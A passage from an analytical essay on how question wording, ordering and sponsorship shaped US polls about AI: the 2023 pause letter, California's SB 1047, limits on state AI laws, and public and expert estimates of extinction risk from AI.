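or 7.5 percentage points. The observed gap of four points could be chance, but a true gap of ten points would fit the data as well. The technology leaders' names may have raised support moderately without the experiment being able to detect it.

The original question drew 69% support in the first poll and 61% in the second. That eight-point gap is twice the gap between the bare and original wordings within one poll, and it exceeds the sampling error for the comparison, which is about five points. The letter was more recent news at the time of the first poll, on 3 April. The preceding questions also differed. In the first poll, respondents had just been asked whether AI would become more intelligent than humans, while in the second they had considered nine possible causes of human extinction, including AI. That list also included nuclear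 weapons and world war, which may have made AI look less urgent by comparison, although thinking about extinction might be expected to increase support for a pause.

Rethink Priorities found the lowest support, and its survey differed from YouGov's in three ways. Its question made the letter sound less widely supported by mentioning "some" signatories instead of more than 1,000. It offered a neutral answer, which YouGov did not, and 20% of respondents chose it. It also recruited through Prolific, which supplies online respondents, and adjusted the results to match the American population.

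The neutral answer can't account for the whole drop. If it had drawn from both sides in proportion to their size, supporters would still have outnumbered opponents by three to one, as in YouGov's balanced version, rather than by two to one. Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral framing might explain the lower support. The sample might also explain some of it. When Rethink Priorities asked in the same survey whether a federal agency should regulate AI in the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, 70% said yes and 21% said no. Monmouth University had asked a very similar question in January 2023 and found 55% in favour and 41% against. Three months of news about chatbots may have changed some people's minds, but a difference between the samples could easily have contributed.

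Even so, supporters led by at least 26 points in all five versions. This is good evidence that in April 2023 more Americans liked the idea of a short pause than disliked it, but weaker evidence of how the idea would have fared in a political fight, because none of the five questions was slanted against a pause. The critics in YouGov's version cited lost economic and social benefits, but no version mentioned that China might use the six months to catch up or raised the problem of who would enforce the pause.

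Many Americans do express those worries when pollsters bring them up. Just Capital (2026), a non-profit that surveys Americans about business, asked about five possible downsides of pausing AI development. Four in ten said it would be a major problem if the United States lost its technological or military dominance, and 35% said the same about the difficulty of getting foreign AI companies to cooperate. Supporters of a pause wanted it for different reasons. When asked what they most wanted addressed during one, 21% named data privacy and security, 20% named AI safety, loss of control or harm by AI, and 16% named the accuracy of what AI produces. Nearly a quarter named nothing in particular. Most supporters thus gave priority to something other than the risks to humanity that the open letter raised.

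Polls on longer pauses have found similar levels of support, though the policy is much stronger. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the advocacy group that organised the 2023 letter, reported that just under two-thirds of adults backed an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Such a pause might never end. Nearly three-quarters in the same survey supported slow, heavily regulated development. If everyone answered both questions, at least a third must have supported both a pause and slow development. These respondents may have taken both to mean "be careful", in which case a legislator cannot tell from either figure which policy they would choose.

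### "Too fast" is not a policy

By 2026 pollsters were asking more often about the speed of AI development than about a pause. In late September the AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel. It found that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), and 27% thought the pace was about right (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

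The share saying "too fast" is fairly stable when the question changes slightly. In February, 63% chose "too quickly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), even though 16% chose the "not sure" option. Pew's shares for "about the right pace" (19%) and "too slowly" (2%) were lower than AP-NORC's. When they have to choose, people who aren't sure therefore seem more likely to say the pace is fine than to say it is too fast. In early May, 71% told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast.

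The gap between the parties is less stable. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast", a difference of 22 points. In YouGov's poll of late May and early June, the figures were 71% and 66%, a difference of 5 points. Fortune reports that by the autumn, leaders of some AI companies were calling for a slowdown and President Trump had pushed back, so some Republicans may have followed the president. The two polls also used different samples, and AP-NORC asked specifically about AI in the United States, which may have made respondents think of competition with China. Either poll could be cited as evidence that the issue is bipartisan, but YouGov's supports that claim much better.

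AP-NORC's 64% and the 69% who supported a pause in 2023 come from questions about different things, so the similar figures don't show that opinion has barely changed. "Too fast" is a judgement about the pace of AI, and it doesn't specify what should be done or who should do it. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a pause, because they expect other countries to carry on, distrust the officials who would enforce it, or think that better testing would be enough. Someone who finds the general pace acceptable might still support a six-month pause for a few very large systems.

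CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published in September, reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A pause is a temporary stop, so it falls between slowing and stopping. Neither this result nor AP-NORC's shows whether support for a pause has held up since 2023.

Some questions on speed do attach a drawback to each answer, but respondents may not find the drawbacks equally bad. In a 2025 Harris poll described in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted companies to go quickly, even if that led to mistakes. "Getting it right" is an attractive phrase, and few people want mistakes. A pollster who offered "cures for diseases sooner" or "years of delay" would be asking about the same choice and would probably find a smaller majority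 for going slowly.

### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 to guard against catastrophes caused by future AI models, such as a weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did more than $500 million of damage. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), it applied to developers who used more than $100 million of computing power to train a model, or spent more than $10 million adapting one. These developers would have had to take reasonable care in writing and following a safety plan, have outsiders audit their compliance every year, and be able to shut down the copies of a model they controlled. They would have decided most of the plan's details themselves.

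Legislators weakened the bill in August 2024. Earlier versions let California's attorney general sue a company for negligent safety practices before any harm had occurred, but the final version allowed this only once a critical harm had happened or was imminent. The amendments also replaced a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, with a smaller board of experts. Polls taken in July and early August therefore concerned a somewhat stricter bill than polls taken in September.

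Groups on both sides commissioned polls while the bill was before the legislature. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for government action against catastrophic AI risks, ran several. Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) reproduces the questionnaire from AIPI's first poll, in July, and AIPI's *Poll* reports another from early August. A few days later, the polling firm Bold Decision ran a survey, which Rosenblatt describes in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). According to The American Prospect, the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, was promoting that survey's results as the Assembly prepared to vote.

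After criticism of AIPI's earlier polls, its director, Daniel Colson, wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who is sceptical of regulating AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the results.

| Poll (2024) | Dates | Sample, all online | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
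| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Bold Decision | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% | 26% |
| Colson and Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% | 13% |

Support for SB 1047 was 37 points lower in Bold Decision's poll than in AIPI's August poll, though the two were less than a week apart. Sampling error is far too small to explain the gap, and nothing suggests that Californians changed their minds within days and then changed them back by September.

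### Comparing the questions clause by clause

The three descriptions of SB 1047 have little in common. Few voters follow state bills closely, so many respondents probably knew little about the bill beyond the description in the questionnaire.

| | AIPI, July | Bold Decision | Colson and Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that develop advanced AI | "Small startup companies" | Developers of large AI models |
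| What they must do | Conduct safety tests | Implement "orders from state bureaucrats" | Follow safety protocols, conduct audits and certify compliance |
| What happens if they don't | Liability, if a model causes catastrophic harm and they took no proper precautions | Fines of potentially tens of millions of dollars | Civil lawsuits by the attorney general |
| New public body | Not mentioned | An agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" | A state board to regulate large models |
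| Case for the bill | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Case against the bill | Lost innovation, red tape, companies leaving, harm to small and open-source developers | Companies leaving and taking investment and jobs with them | Power concentrated in fewer companies, and harm to open-source AI, which helps competition and safety research |
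| Asked just before | Nothing | How important it is for California to lead in AI | Nothing |

Bold Decision gave its respondents a misleading account of whom the bill covered. The bill would have covered a small startup only if it spent the sums that Brookings lists, and Brookings calls the claim that it applied to small businesses and startups potentially the most widespread misrepresentation of the bill. A spokesperson for the Chamber told The American Prospect that the question came directly from language in the bill, and pointed to its financial penalties. The bill did contain penalties, but most of the companies that the question applied them to would have been exempt. The new agency's supposed power to decide how anyone may develop AI is also hard to reconcile with a bill under which developers would have written their own safety plans.

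The question also left out the reason for the bill. It didn't mention safety, weapons or cyberattacks. It included one argument against the bill, introduced by "some say", and none in favour. Even respondents who cared a great deal about catastrophic risk couldn't have learned from the question that the bill addressed it.

The preceding question pushed answers in the same direction. Respondents read that California has long led the world in high technology, that many people believe AI will benefit consumers everywhere, and that experts expect it to bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs in five years. 80% then said it was very or somewhat important for California to be the leader in the AI industry. The next question described SB 1047 as a threat to investment and jobs, and asked for an opinion "given everything you just read". Order effects normally depend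 on what happens to be on people's minds, but here the pollster asked respondents to apply the earlier material.

AIPI's July question was much fairer because it gave reasons on both sides, but its wording still favored the bill. Hardly anyone objects to companies testing their products for safety. The liability clause made the bill sound milder than it was in July, when the attorney general could still have sued before any catastrophe. The question also left out the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, which was the least popular part of the bill in AIPI's own poll. When asked about each element separately, 74% supported safety measures for advanced AI and 73% supported an emergency shutdown capability, but only 53% supported the division. Bold Decision's question opened with the regulator and mentioned neither of the two more popular parts.

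Part of the opposing case in AIPI's question was that opponents thought the bill's supporters were "fear mongering", an accusation few opponents would choose as their best argument. Ball's side of the joint questionnaire focused on open-source AI, meaning models that developers publish for anyone to download and change. The argument was that a law written for safety might leave a few large companies in control and make safety research harder.

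None of these comparisons can show how much each clause contributed, because nobody randomly assigned some Californians to see Bold Decision's question without the startups sentence, or AIPI's question after the paragraph on jobs. Bold Decision's poll also offered a neutral option, which 26% chose. AIPI's respondents had no such option, although "not sure" served a similar purpose. Excluding everyone who took neither side makes little difference, with support then at 38% in Bold Decision's poll, 75% in AIPI's July poll and 71% in the joint one.

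The joint poll does help answer the narrower question of whether AIPI had manufactured its majorities. With a sceptic helping to write the text, support was 62%, within the range of AIPI's own results. The new text was less flattering to the bill in most respects, and it mentioned both the state board and the lawsuits. But it kept the bill's official name, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which reads like an argument in favour. It was also about 140 words long, and anyone who had never heard of open-source AI would have struggled with the opposing case. Two authors who disagree can remove the slant that either of them notices, but they are less likely to notice what people outside their field find hard to understand.

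### Why support fell within the joint poll

Later in the joint questionnaire, respondents considered further arguments from both sides and then chose the side they agreed with more. 54% chose the bill's supporters and 28% its opponents. After another question, which named prominent people and organisations on each side, the split was 48% to 33%, a lead of 15 points compared with 37 earlier in the interview.

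Some of the decline comes from a change in wording, because the first question measured support for the bill and the second measured agreement with its supporters. Someone who favours SB 1047 as a reasonable precaution but finds talk of catastrophe overblown would count as a supporter on the first question but perhaps not on the second.

The arguments had also changed. In the second question, opponents said that laws should focus on harms AI is already causing and leave long-term risks to the national government, which gave people who wanted regulation a reason to reject this particular bill. Later in the same poll, 34% said that only the federal government should regulate AI. The opposing case was probably also better written. When AIPI asked a similar question in July and August, using its own summary with the line about fear-mongering, 16% sided with the opponents both times. When Ball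 helped write the case, 28% did. The samples and dates differ, but a sponsor who writes both sides of a debate may easily, and unintentionally, write the other side badly.

The third question named some of the bill's supporters and critics. The supporters included the artificial-intelligence pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Los Angeles Times, a large trade union and Elon Musk. The critics included Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, and London Breed, the Democratic mayor of San Francisco. Agreement with the bill's side fell among Democrats from 68% on the first question to 61% on the second and 50% on the third. Among Republicans it was 53%, 46% and 47%. The names seem to have lowered agreement by 11 points among Democrats but not among Republicans, as one would expect if Democrats were following Pelosi or avoiding Musk.

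Because the same people answered the questions in the same order, the poll can't separate the effect of the names from the effect of having already heard two rounds of argument. The third question is probably the closest to real politics, where voters learn about a bill from politicians and newspapers they already like or dislike. Support of 62% after one neutral paragraph and 48% after a reminder of who supports and opposes the bill can both be accurate, because they reflect different stages of a public debate.

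In AIPI's July poll, support also fell when the questions moved from the bill itself to what politicians should do about it. 59% supported the bill, but 52% said the governor should sign it and 47% said their representatives should vote for it. Opposition fell too, from 20% to 14% on signing and 15% on voting. Respondents moved from both sides to "not sure", which rose from 22% to 34% on signing and 38% on voting.

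### What a sponsor gains by choosing the words

The results of the SB 1047 polls matched the interests of whoever paid for or promoted them. The American Prospect reports that AIPI found 70% support in another poll in late August, and that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, found 77% in May. Economic Security Project Action, another co-sponsor, commissioned a national poll from YouGov and announced 80% support twelve days before the governor's deadline (*New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047*, 2024). Opponents led only in the poll that the Chamber of Commerce promoted.

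AIPI says its role is to "gauge and shape public opinion". It also says politicians have an incentive to back policies that slow AI down because most voters want them. After the August poll, Colson called the results an "undeniable public mandate" for the stronger version of the bill. But in July, 38% of AIPI's respondents had been unsure how their representatives should vote.

A poll's sponsor can decide what most respondents know about an unfamiliar bill, and that can reverse the result. The sponsor can also decide what to publish, and when. The Chamber's poll appeared in Politico's California newsletter before the Chamber had released the full questionnaire, so early readers saw that a plurality opposed SB 1047 without seeing how Bold Decision had described it. A summary can also go beyond what the poll measured. Rosenblatt's says voters "express great concern" that laws such as SB 1047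 would hurt jobs and innovation, but among the five questions he published, there was no question asking whether they thought so. A plurality opposed the bill after reading that claim in the questionnaire.

Opinion on who should regulate AI also appeared to reverse between two polls. When Bold Decision asked where policies on safe AI were "best addressed", 51% said at the federal level and 25% said at the state level. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34% wanted to leave AI to the federal government. These answers are compatible, because someone can prefer a national law and still want a state law if no national one is coming. A lobbyist who quotes only the first result accurately reports which level of government people prefer, but conceals their views on the decision facing the legislature.

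Bold Decision used the harshest wording, giving respondents an argument against the bill and none for it, yet 28% still supported the bill and 46% opposed it. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told The American Prospect it was surprising that such a slanted question had not produced more opposition. Wiener complained that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The result is a fair measure of what Californians think of fining startups for disobeying bureaucrats, but Wiener's complaint is the best reason not to treat it as a measure of opinion on SB 1047.

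This also explains most of the contrast with the pause. The pause polls gave people different reasons but asked everyone about the same simple policy, a six-month break, while the SB 1047 polls described the policy itself in different ways. A new reason can sway an undecided person, but a false description can make even a firm supporter of AI safety oppose a law they would have liked. Support for the pause might fall just as much if a poll's sponsor described it as, for example, an order shutting down American laboratories while China's stayed open.

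The bill passed both houses. The Senate approved an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, and the initial Assembly vote was 41 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, two weeks after the joint poll. He then convened a group of experts to advise on rules for the most advanced models, according to Senator Wiener's office. Wiener followed with SB 53, which turned safety commitments the companies had already made voluntarily into legal duties, and Newsom signed it in 2025.

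### Barring states from regulating AI

In May 2025 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology and opposed the ban, polled 1,022 voters with the firm Echelon Insights. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) gives results for three questions on much the same subject.

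On one question, 59% of respondents (50% of Republicans) opposed including the ban on state AI laws in the budget bill. On a second, 70% (68% of Republicans) said Congress should not prohibit state laws because doing so could roll back protections for children online. On a third, 81% (78% of Republicans) agreed that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

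Opposition to the ban rose by 22 points as the questions moved from asking about the provision itself, to giving a reason to reject it, to asking whether people agreed with a statement against it. The result from the first question is the most useful to a member of Congress, who had to vote on the provision. Even on that question, more Republicans opposed the ban than supported it, by 50% to 31%.

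In November 2025 another advocacy group, Demand Progress, polled 2,257 likely voters on federal limits to state AI laws. The first question in its *National AI Toplines* (2025) was whether respondents trusted AI companies to give safety enough priority, and 70% said they did not. Respondents answered the remaining questions with that answer fresh in their minds, much as Bold Decision's respondents answered the question on SB 1047 after reading about 11 million new jobs.

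## Questions about human extinction

In September 2026 Quinnipiac University asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Of those surveyed, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The university combined the first two groups in the headline of its press release, for a total of 73%.

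People can be concerned about something they think unlikely, which is why they buy fire insurance, so this result doesn't show that nearly three-quarters of Americans expect AI to wipe out humanity. The phrase "could potentially" also covers even remote possibilities. When YouGov asked a similar question in 2023, Rethink Priorities pointed out that "concerned" might mean that respondents thought extinction was probable, thought it would be terrible if it happened, or felt anxious about the idea.

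Asking people directly whether extinction is likely can produce a much lower figure than the 73% who were concerned in Quinnipiac's poll. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). If 27% of Quinnipiac's respondents had also thought extinction likely, at least 46% would have been concerned without thinking it likely. The comparison is rough, because Quinnipiac polled all adults rather than only registered voters, and did so after a round of public warnings about rogue AI agents.

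"Likely" is an imprecise word too. Android Central (2025) covered an October 2025 poll by YouGov and Yahoo under the headline that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. If the headline is accurate, more than a tenth of respondents must have given both answers. The answers don't strictly conflict, since AI could destroy humanity without being more intelligent than people, but some respondents probably hadn't thought hard about how they fit together.

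Respondents may also have had different dangers in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. Some of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of terrorists using a chatbot, which a law against uncontrollable AI would do little to prevent.

### Eight results from spring 2023

Spring 2023 is the best period for comparing questions because YouGov and Rethink Priorities asked Americans about AI and extinction in many different ways within two months. YouGov (2023) asked, "How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI will ..." and has since repeated the question several times. Rethink Priorities (2023) asked about a public statement on extinction and also asked for a numerical probability.

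| Poll (2023) | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | How concerned people are that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | How likely AI is to end the human race, with no time limit | 44% very or somewhat likely |
| Rethink Priorities, 21 April | How much people worry in daily life about AI's negative effects on them and on society | 28% a fair amount or more |
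| Same survey | How likely AI is to cause extinction within 50 years | 22% moderately likely or more |
| Same survey | How likely AI is to cause extinction within 10 years | 9% moderately likely or more |
| Same survey | Which single cause of extinction is the most likely | 4% chose AI |
| Rethink Priorities, 2–3 June | Whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 59% agreed |
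| Same survey | The percentage chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median answer 15% |

The results range from 4% to 59% within two months, and public opinion can't have changed that much in that time. The questions measure at least five different things: concern when a pollster raises the subject, worry in everyday life, agreement with a statement, AI's rank among other threats, and the probability people put on extinction. Without contradicting themselves, someone could be concerned when asked, seldom worry, agree with the statement, rank nuclear war higher and put the chance of extinction at 1%.

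### Concern, likelihood and everyday worry

In its second poll, YouGov again found that 46% of respondents were concerned about AI causing human extinction, even though it had changed the questionnaire. It no longer asked about superhuman AI or the pause before it asked about extinction, and it let respondents say that AI could not possibly end humanity, which one in ten did.

That second poll also shows that concern and perceived likelihood are different measures. They were close for AI, at 46% and 44%, but 62% thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to end the human race and only 42% were concerned about it. AI ranked fifth of nine causes on concern and seventh on likelihood, where asteroids overtook it. A quarter of respondents thought an alien invasion at least somewhat likely to end the human race, so many people seem to use "somewhat likely" to mean little more than "I can't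 rule it out".

Naming a cause of extinction also raises concern. Early in the same poll, before any cause had come up, 43% were concerned about the human race ending. Later, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would end it. The first figure should have been at least as high as the second, because anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons should also fear extinction. YouGov attributes the reversal to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more probable than the general event that includes it. Naming AI in a question could have the same effect, because it also gives respondents a specific story.

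Far fewer people worried about AI in their daily lives. Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all, even though its question covered every negative effect of AI, including lost jobs. The figure was 68% in June. Worry was also more closely related to expecting net harm from AI than to expecting extinction. Politicians would therefore be wrong to assume that the 46% of Americans who were concerned about the end of the human race worry about it every day.

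The 2026 survey of voters measured salience, or how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. According to Jain, a quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI likely but didn't name AI, which leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did name it. Jain suggests that the danger remains theoretical for people until it affects their own lives. The headline's "don't care" is too strong, because people can care about AI and still name two other issues.

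The time limit also matters. In Rethink Priorities' April survey, the share who thought extinction at least moderately likely was 9% for a 10-year period and 22% for a 50-year period. The answer options were the same, so the longer period must account for most of the difference. YouGov's figure of 44% is harder to explain, because YouGov set no time limit and also used a different scale. A person who thinks the chance is one in ten might choose "only slightly likely" on Rethink Priorities' scale and "somewhat likely" on YouGov's, and only the second answer would count towards the headline figure.

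Some people may also have kept their fears to themselves, perhaps to avoid sounding unhinged. Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what percentage of Americans would call extinction within ten years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the share who gave that answer themselves. Respondents may instead have overestimated how worried other people were.

### Agreeing that extinction should be a priority

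In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement signed by prominent AI researchers and company leaders: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." When Rethink Priorities showed the statement to 2,407 adults, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. When it asked whether they supported the statement, 58% did and 22% opposed it. Neither version of the question included an opposing statement, so people's tendency to agree with what they are shown could have raised both majorities.

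Respondents could agree that preventing human extinction from AI should be a priority without thinking extinction was likely. In the same survey, the most common estimate of its probability was about 1%, and a 1% chance of extinction is a good reason to prioritize preventing it.

Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a later survey in which a new sample responded to the statement and explained their answers. About 31% disagreed. Of these, 36% said other problems mattered more, often climate change, and 22% said AI was not a threat yet. Only 23% said AI would not cause extinction, which is about 7% of the whole sample. Many objected to the comparison with nuclear war and might have accepted a statement without it.

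The comparison may even have reversed the difference between age groups. In YouGov's second poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Yet in Rethink Priorities' survey, people aged 18 to 24 were the age group most likely to disagree with the statement. Among those who disagreed, 43% of younger people said that other problems mattered more, compared with 28% of older people. An analyst who had only the responses to the statement would have concluded that young people were the least worried about extinction.

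### AI's rank among the threats

In August 2025 YouGov gave 1,128 adult citizens a list of eleven threats and asked them to select up to three as "the most likely to cause human extinction". Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34%, a pandemic with 26% and an asteroid with 22%. "Robots / artificial intelligence" was fifth with 16%, just ahead of a volcano or tsunami.

Letting respondents choose at most three threats excludes most people who merely can't rule a threat out. Only 2% chose alien invasion, which a quarter of Americans in a 2023 survey had called at least somewhat likely to end humanity. But the 16% who chose AI doesn't measure how many people expect it to cause extinction. Someone who thinks all eleven threats are very unlikely can still choose the three likeliest, and someone who gives AI a 20% chance of causing extinction will leave it out if three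 others seem more likely. Rethink Priorities' 4% was lower partly because its respondents could choose only one cause.

The list also reminds people of threats they wouldn't have thought of. In 2023 YouGov showed people in Britain a list of possible causes of extinction, and about 17% chose AI. The next year Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down three things likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years, and an estimated 9% of the public would have mentioned AI. Climate change rose from 38% with the list to 58% without it. Most people in the 2024 survey wrote down three causes, whereas YouGov's respondents had ticked only about two. That difference would tend to raise every share, which makes the fall for AI more striking. Perhaps people seldom think of extinction by AI unprompted, or perhaps they feel silly mentioning it before a pollster does.

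Limiting how many items respondents can choose from a list can also distort differences between the parties. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, a gap barely larger than sampling error. Rethink Priorities had found a similar pattern in 2023, with 6% and 3%. But 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left Democrats fewer choices for anything else. When YouGov asked instead how concerned people were that "a technology" would end the human race, Democrats were more concerned, by 46% to 37%.

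### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

Even when a survey asks for a number instead of using vague words like "concerned" or "likely", the results can support very different headlines. When Rethink Priorities asked people for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the mean answer was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%, while 13% of people said there was no chance. A minority of very high answers pulled the mean up.

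People also use numbers loosely. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said on a podcast that she was an optimist about AI and extinction. When the interviewer asked whether she thought the chance was zero, she said it was "maybe like 15%". Ezra Karger tells the story in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He is research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, and he led an experiment on this problem.

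In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) estimated the chances of various catastrophes. It also surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States, according to a post by the institute and Bridget Williams. The graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. Their estimate for AI fell between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI specialists' 3%.

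The institute then asked the same group a different question. It first showed them ten events with their probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The institute's report gives new medians of 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

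A chance of 5% is 1 in 20, and 2% is 1 in 50, so the estimates fell by these factors:

any cause: 15,000,000 / 20 = 750,000

AI: 30,000,000 / 50 = 600,000

A 2% chance of extinction is about 600,000 times as high as a 1 in 30 million chance. In a world of eight billion people, the first is equivalent to 160 million expected deaths and the second to about 270. A government that weighed the cost of a safety law against those deaths could reach opposite conclusions depending on which questionnaire's estimate it used.

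The experiment can't show why the estimates fell, because the institute changed two things at once. Participants answered in odds instead of percentages, and they saw examples of rare events. The switch to odds could have lowered the estimates because 1% looks like the lowest answer above zero on a scale from 0 to 100, and hardly anyone would think of typing 0.000003%. With odds, people can go lower by adding zeros, and they may be used to hearing long odds for lotteries. The examples could also have lowered the estimates through anchoring, the tendency to give a number close to one that has just been mentioned. Participants had also answered before, and some may have taken the second questionnaire as a hint that their first answers were too high.

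One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* thought giving examples would have a larger effect than asking for odds instead of percentages. Another expected asking for odds to lower the estimates even with very few examples. To separate the two effects, the institute would need to randomly assign new participants to four groups: percentages with examples, percentages without examples, odds with examples, and odds without examples. If the two odds groups gave similar estimates, far below those of the two percentage groups, the examples would have had little effect.

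When the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that was left, according to Karger in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris. They may have meant that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list, and the number they gave depended on the list. This is good evidence that the examples affect some people's answers, but it doesn't show how much the odds format contributed.

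Examples may also make estimates more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he mentioned the lightning figure, she changed her guess to one in 70,000. His figure was about one in 50,000. One person's guess proves little, but researchers can run the same test with many people and many rare events whose frequencies are known. They can't check an estimate of extinction that way. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that even skilled forecasters are limited in what they can predict about unprecedented events.

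Until a survey tests the two changes separately, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is safe to quote as the probability the public puts on extinction from AI. Results also vary among surveys that ask for a percentage. Rethink Priorities' median of 15% was more than seven times the graduates' 2%, although both surveys asked about AI and the year 2100. The samples differed, and ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

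### Three questions for AI researchers

Advocates and journalists often turn from the public to experts, who know the technology. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some were randomly assigned one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

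| Cause in the question | Time limit | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| "Future AI advances" | Next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction. The second question should therefore have produced a lower probability than the first, or at most the same one. Its mean was 3.2 points higher. Grace and colleagues report standard deviations of 23 and 26 points, so the margin for the difference is

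1.96 × √(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) = 2.3 points

and chance is an unlikely explanation. Their 2022 survey, with far fewer answers, had also produced the higher mean and median for the question about control. The likeliest reason is the one YouGov gave for the public's answers on nuclear weapons, that a specific story is easier to believe than a general possibility.

The medians make the effect look larger than it is. People tend to give round numbers, so a moderate shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. A journalist could then report that experts' estimate of the risk had doubled, when the mean had risen by about a fifth. Adding the 100-year limit lowered the mean by 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error of about 2.1 points.

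A fourth question asked researchers how good or bad the long-run result would be if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the worst outcome, the median was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Having to give every other outcome a share may have discouraged high answers. The share of researchers who gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% on this question to 51% across the other three, so a campaigner could say that half the field sees at least that much risk, while a critic could say that not much more than a third does.

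These gaps are far smaller than the graduates' 600,000-fold drop, but nobody asked the researchers the question using odds and examples of rare events. Grace and colleagues think such a large fall is unlikely among experts, since those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities. This is weak evidence at best, because people who already feared AI had more reason to think about it. The researchers' forecasts of dates did change a lot with the wording. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but by 2116 when asked about every *occupation*.

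### Comparisons that hold up

Nuclear war, climate change and pandemics ranked above AI as causes of human extinction whichever question the pollster used. For nuclear war, this was true of Americans when YouGov asked about concern, asked about likelihood or let them choose three threats, and when Rethink Priorities let them choose only one. It was also true of British respondents who wrote down their own answers. More Americans were concerned about AI than about asteroids, but more thought an asteroid likely to end the human race. The size of nuclear war's lead over AI is never safe to quote because it depends on the question. It was less than two to one on concern and ten to one when people had to choose a single cause. The latest of these polls is from August 2025, so the order may have changed since.

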